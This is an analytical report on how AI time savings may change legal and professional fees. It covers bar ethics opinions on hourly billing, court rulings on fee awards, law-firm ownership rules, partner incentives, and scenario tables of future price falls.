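A repriced contract can also go out of date as AI saves more hours. Suppose AI saves 10% of the hours on a job in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on up to 50% in the fifth. If a fifth of the five-year contracts renew each year and each new price reflects that year's saving, the average contract after five years reflects a saving of 30%, while AI is saving 50%. IT clients avoid some of this delay by demanding discounts for savings that their suppliers haven't made yet.

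Competitive bidding can lower prices sooner. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters finding that explicit AI discounts began to appear in tenders for legal work during 2026. But running a tender takes a legal department several weeks, which is hard to justify for a single $40,000 job. Companies are more likely to put a whole year's supplier contracts out to bid, so lower prices again tend to reach routine work first.

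### May lawyers charge for the time AI saved?

Under American ethics rules, lawyers who bill by the hour may not charge for time that AI saves them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, allows a lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving instructions to an AI tool to charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. The lawyer may not charge for the hours the draft would once have taken, or for learning to use a tool that will serve many clients. In 2023, the State Bar of California had already barred hourly charges for time saved by AI, according to its *Panel 4 Written Materials*. The Texas bar's ethics committee did the same in February 2025. An Alabama opinion, which the National Law Review summarises, adds no new duty for lawyers who use AI but applies their existing duty to charge reasonable fees.

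Suppose a motion that used to take four hours at $400 an hour, or $1,600, now takes one hour, with 15 minutes spent instructing the AI and 45 minutes reviewing its work. The lawyer may bill $400 for that hour. These rules limit the hourly rate only by requiring a reasonable fee, but even if the rate rose 7% a year, the bill would take about 20 years to return to $1,600.

A lawyer who charges a flat fee keeps the gain from faster work immediately, but guidance on this conflicts. The American Bar Association warns in an advisory opinion that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. The Virginia State Bar rejects that view, partly because using AI well is a skill that lawyers can charge for. Each state sets its own rules, so a Virginia lawyer can safely rely on the state bar's guidance.

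These rules give firms a reason to switch from hourly billing to fixed fees for the work that AI speeds up most. Norton Rose calls its existing fixed fees and similar arrangements a "viable win-win". Clients get a predictable price, and Virginia's opinion protects them by requiring lawyers to explain the basis of their fee adequately. Lawyers may have to explain more if AI has greatly reduced their time. Clients can use that explanation when they negotiate the next year's fee.

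Courts have been reluctant to cut legal fees on the grounds that lawyers used AI. Flux Drive, a maker of equipment for industrial motors, sued several people over trade secrets. Three of them got the case against them dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, and a Colorado law entitled them to their legal costs. Flux Drive argued that the bill should have been lower because the defendants' lawyers used AI. On 30 October 2026, the federal appeals court in Denver upheld the full award of $114,663. It accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, but Colliander reports that it put the burden of proof on the party challenging the bill, and Flux Drive had no evidence that the hours were unreasonable.

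An English judge had taken a similar position earlier in the year, in a patent case described in *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026). One side asked the court to cut the other's budget for disclosing documents, arguing that AI should make the work cheaper. The judge refused to cut it on that basis.

Both rulings concern what one side in a lawsuit can recover from the other, so they don't stop a client from negotiating fees with its own lawyers. They also show how hard it is for an outsider to prove a saving from AI. Flux Drive would have needed the firm's software logs, or figures for what similar cases cost at firms that use AI well. As more of those figures become available, the same argument could succeed.

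Judges are more willing to question a rate, because they can compare it with what other lawyers charge. According to LawFuel's *BigLaw Billing Rates Hit $3,000 as Judge Pushes Back* (2026), a judge decided in October 2026 that the time of a partner who charged $3,000 an hour was worth $1,600 an hour. The partner's firm still collected $22.67 million.

The cheapest option may be to handle a legal case without a lawyer. Lee also describes two tenants in their seventies who couldn't afford a lawyer and paid £1,488 for a year's subscription to an AI research tool. They won their appeal against a possession order, and the High Court made the housing association reimburse the subscription. At £200 an hour, the same amount would have paid for about seven and a half hours of a solicitor's time.

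### Who may sell cheaper legal work?

In most American states only lawyers may own a law firm or share its fees, and only lawyers may give legal advice for money. A software company with a cheap way to handle employment disputes therefore can't open a law firm, and a law firm that wants to undercut its rivals can't sell shares to pay for several years of losses.

Arizona abolished its ban on nonlawyers owning law firms in 2021, and in 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by KPMG. Other states may go the opposite way. Above the Law's *Legal Ethics Roundup* (2026) listed possible limits on investment in Illinois law firms among its February headlines.

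England and Wales have allowed outsiders to own law firms since about 2011, under a 2007 law. They also reserve much less work for lawyers. Conducting a lawsuit requires authorisation, but anyone may draft a will or advise on a contract for a fee. Garfield needed its regulator's approval because it helps clients go to court, while a company that only reviewed supplier contracts would not need it.

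Looser ownership rules haven't been enough to bring down fees at the top of the market, since the largest British firms were still growing in 2026 after 15 years under such rules. The looser rules may have encouraged more variety. Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 Hour Problem* reports that 27% of North American firms have a non-traditional service division or a partnership with an alternative provider, compared with 76% across the UK, Europe and Australia. That gap is weak evidence of the effect of ownership rules, because American firms can form such partnerships under the present rules and some European countries also restrict outside owners.

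Consultants and IT contractors need no licence, so a three-person firm with good AI tools can legally bid against Accenture. The obstacle is persuading a bank to trust three people with its payment system. The law is stricter for audit firms, which licensed auditors generally have to control.

### Why firms resist cutting their own prices

The partners who decide whether a firm cuts its prices also receive its profits. Above the Law, an American legal news site, published a worked example in 2025 of a practice group with four partners, eight senior associates and twelve juniors. With AI, the group halves the number of juniors and everyone who remains bills fewer hours. The article assumes the group can also raise every hourly rate by 50%. The last column shows what happens if rates stay the same.

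| | Before AI | With AI, rates up 50% | With AI, old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours billed | 48,400 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Revenue | $28.9m | $28.6m | $19.1m |
| Costs | $16.5m | $15.4m | $15.4m |
| Profit | $12.4m | $13.2m | $3.7m |

At the old rates, profit falls by 70%, because the firm loses the margin on junior hours and still pays the same rent. To keep its original profit, the group would need to raise its rates by about 46% or find a lot of new work. If it does the same work at the higher rates, its clients pay 99% of the old price for 42% fewer hours. The article recommends software for analysing billing records and names a vendor, so there is a commercial motive for telling firms that they can increase their profit. It doesn't show that clients would accept the increase in rates, which would take about six years at the 2025 pace.

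Partners also differ in how long they will stay at the firm. Suppose a lower-priced service costs each partner $200,000 a year for two years, then adds $100,000 a year, so that it breaks even after six years. A partner who plans to retire in five loses $100,000 overall and will probably vote against it, while a 40-year-old should vote for it.

Billing targets for associates also slow the change. An associate who has to bill 1,900 hours gains nothing by finishing a job in 70 hours instead of 100 unless another job is waiting. Norton Rose expects its lawyers to put the time they save into "higher-value strategic work on the same matter" or into other matters. If they spend it on the same matter, the client gets more thorough advice but not a smaller bill.

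Firms can change these incentives. A&O Shearman plans to spend $1.1 billion on AI over five years and wants each practice group to spend at least 3% of its billable time building its own tools, according to the Swedish site Realtid. For an associate with a target of 1,900 hours, 3% is 57 hours a year, which would otherwise bring in about $26,000 at $450 an hour. The plan should save more hours, but it doesn't commit the firm to sharing the savings with clients.

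### How one price cut leads to others

A client with several suppliers can use one low bid to push down the others' prices. Suppose a company buys ten $40,000 jobs a year from each of ten law firms, and one firm cuts its price by 25%. If the other nine don't react, the company's average price falls by only 2.5%. If the company shows them the bid and they cut their prices by 12.5%, the average falls by nearly 14%. This works only if the cheaper firm could take on some of the others' jobs.

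News of a price cut spreads slowly between companies. Companies can compare their legal bills through databases that pool invoices from many clients, but the full price of a long case may take years to reach the data. Published benchmarks mostly report hourly rates, which can rise while jobs get cheaper, so law firms may use them to justify raising their own rates. Shared data will spread lower prices only when it includes the price of a finished job. People may spread that information sooner, for example when an in-house lawyer who bought contract reviews for $2,800 moves to a company that pays $4,000.

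A discount can also spread from one profession to another if the same purchasing office buys from both. A buyer who has just negotiated 25% off an IT contract is likely to ask the consultants and the auditor for a similar discount. The timing in 2026 fits this explanation, since companies were pressing Accenture and the Big Four for AI savings at the end of August, within days of the first reports about the Wall Street banks' demands on their lawyers. But the companies and the banks may have been reacting separately to the same improvement in AI. In many companies, the legal department chooses the lawyers and the board's audit committee oversees the auditor, so this effect is probably strongest between IT services and consulting.

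### Fast, middle and slow paths

The table applies the formula to three possible futures, starting at the end of 2026. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates, and describe a mix of professional work. The last two columns show the change from today's average price if prices would otherwise have risen by 4% or 7% a year. The 4% rate is close to the average increase for American legal services since 2009.

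| Path | After | Work using AI | Repriced | Hours saved | Passed on | Fall due to AI | Net change, 4% a year | Net change, 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 year | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 5.4% | −2% | +1% |
| | 3 years | 80% | 90% | 45% | 80% | 25.9% | −17% | −9% |
| | 5 years | 90% | 100% | 60% | 90% | 48.6% | −37% | −28% |
| Middle | 1 year | 45% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 1.6% | +2% | +5% |
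| | 3 years | 60% | 70% | 35% | 50% | 7.4% | +4% | +14% |
| | 5 years | 75% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 18.2% | −1% | +15% |
| Slow | 1 year | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 0.3% | +4% | +7% |
| | 3 years | 45% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.4% | +11% | +21% |
| | 5 years | 55% | 70% | 25% | 35% | 3.4% | +18% | +36% |

On the fast path, most clients lift their restrictions, buy routine work through bids, and trust models enough to accept spot checks. The slow path can happen even if the technology works. If clients on that path received the entire saving after five years instead of 35% of it, prices would still be only 9.6% lower than without AI, because the other three terms would limit the reduction.

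Even the fast path would be hard to notice after one year. On the middle path with 4% underlying growth, the average job costs about the same in 2031 as it does now. But hourly rates rise on work that uses AI and has been repriced. Such a job takes 45% fewer hours and costs 27% less than it otherwise would, so after five annual increases of 4%, its hourly rate is about 61% higher than today's.

Published forecasts are mostly too vague to place exactly on one path. *AI comes for the billable hour* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that Ian McDougall, president of the LexisNexis Rule of Law Foundation, considers hourly charging already "intellectually, commercially and ethically indefensible". LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, and an indefensible practice can still last for decades. Max Junestrand, chief executive of Legora, which also sells legal AI, expects charges based on usage or outcomes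 to make sense for law firms and their clients, but like McDougall he gives no date or price.

Lawyers expect a slower change. In a LexisNexis survey of private-practice lawyers in the UK and Ireland, nearly 40% expected to adjust their billing because of AI (Law360's *More Law Firms To Review Billing Methods As AI Use Soars*). Even if they all did so within three years, the share would be below the slow path's figure for repricing. But some may have meant they would charge more, and firms that don't plan to change may have to if their rivals do.

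Citigroup's head of legal gives the most specific deadline, expecting a new working model within about a year. Announcing the change helps him bargain as a buyer, but the bank can also act on it by sending its work elsewhere. If he gets his way, Citigroup could get lower prices quickly while smaller clients of the same law firms wait longer.

If the verification argument is right, there is no net saving in hours and the price doesn't fall at all, which is slower than any path in the table. Clients who want 20% off their legal bills would wait a little over two years on the fast path and more than five on the middle one, and firms' annual increases would make both waits longer.
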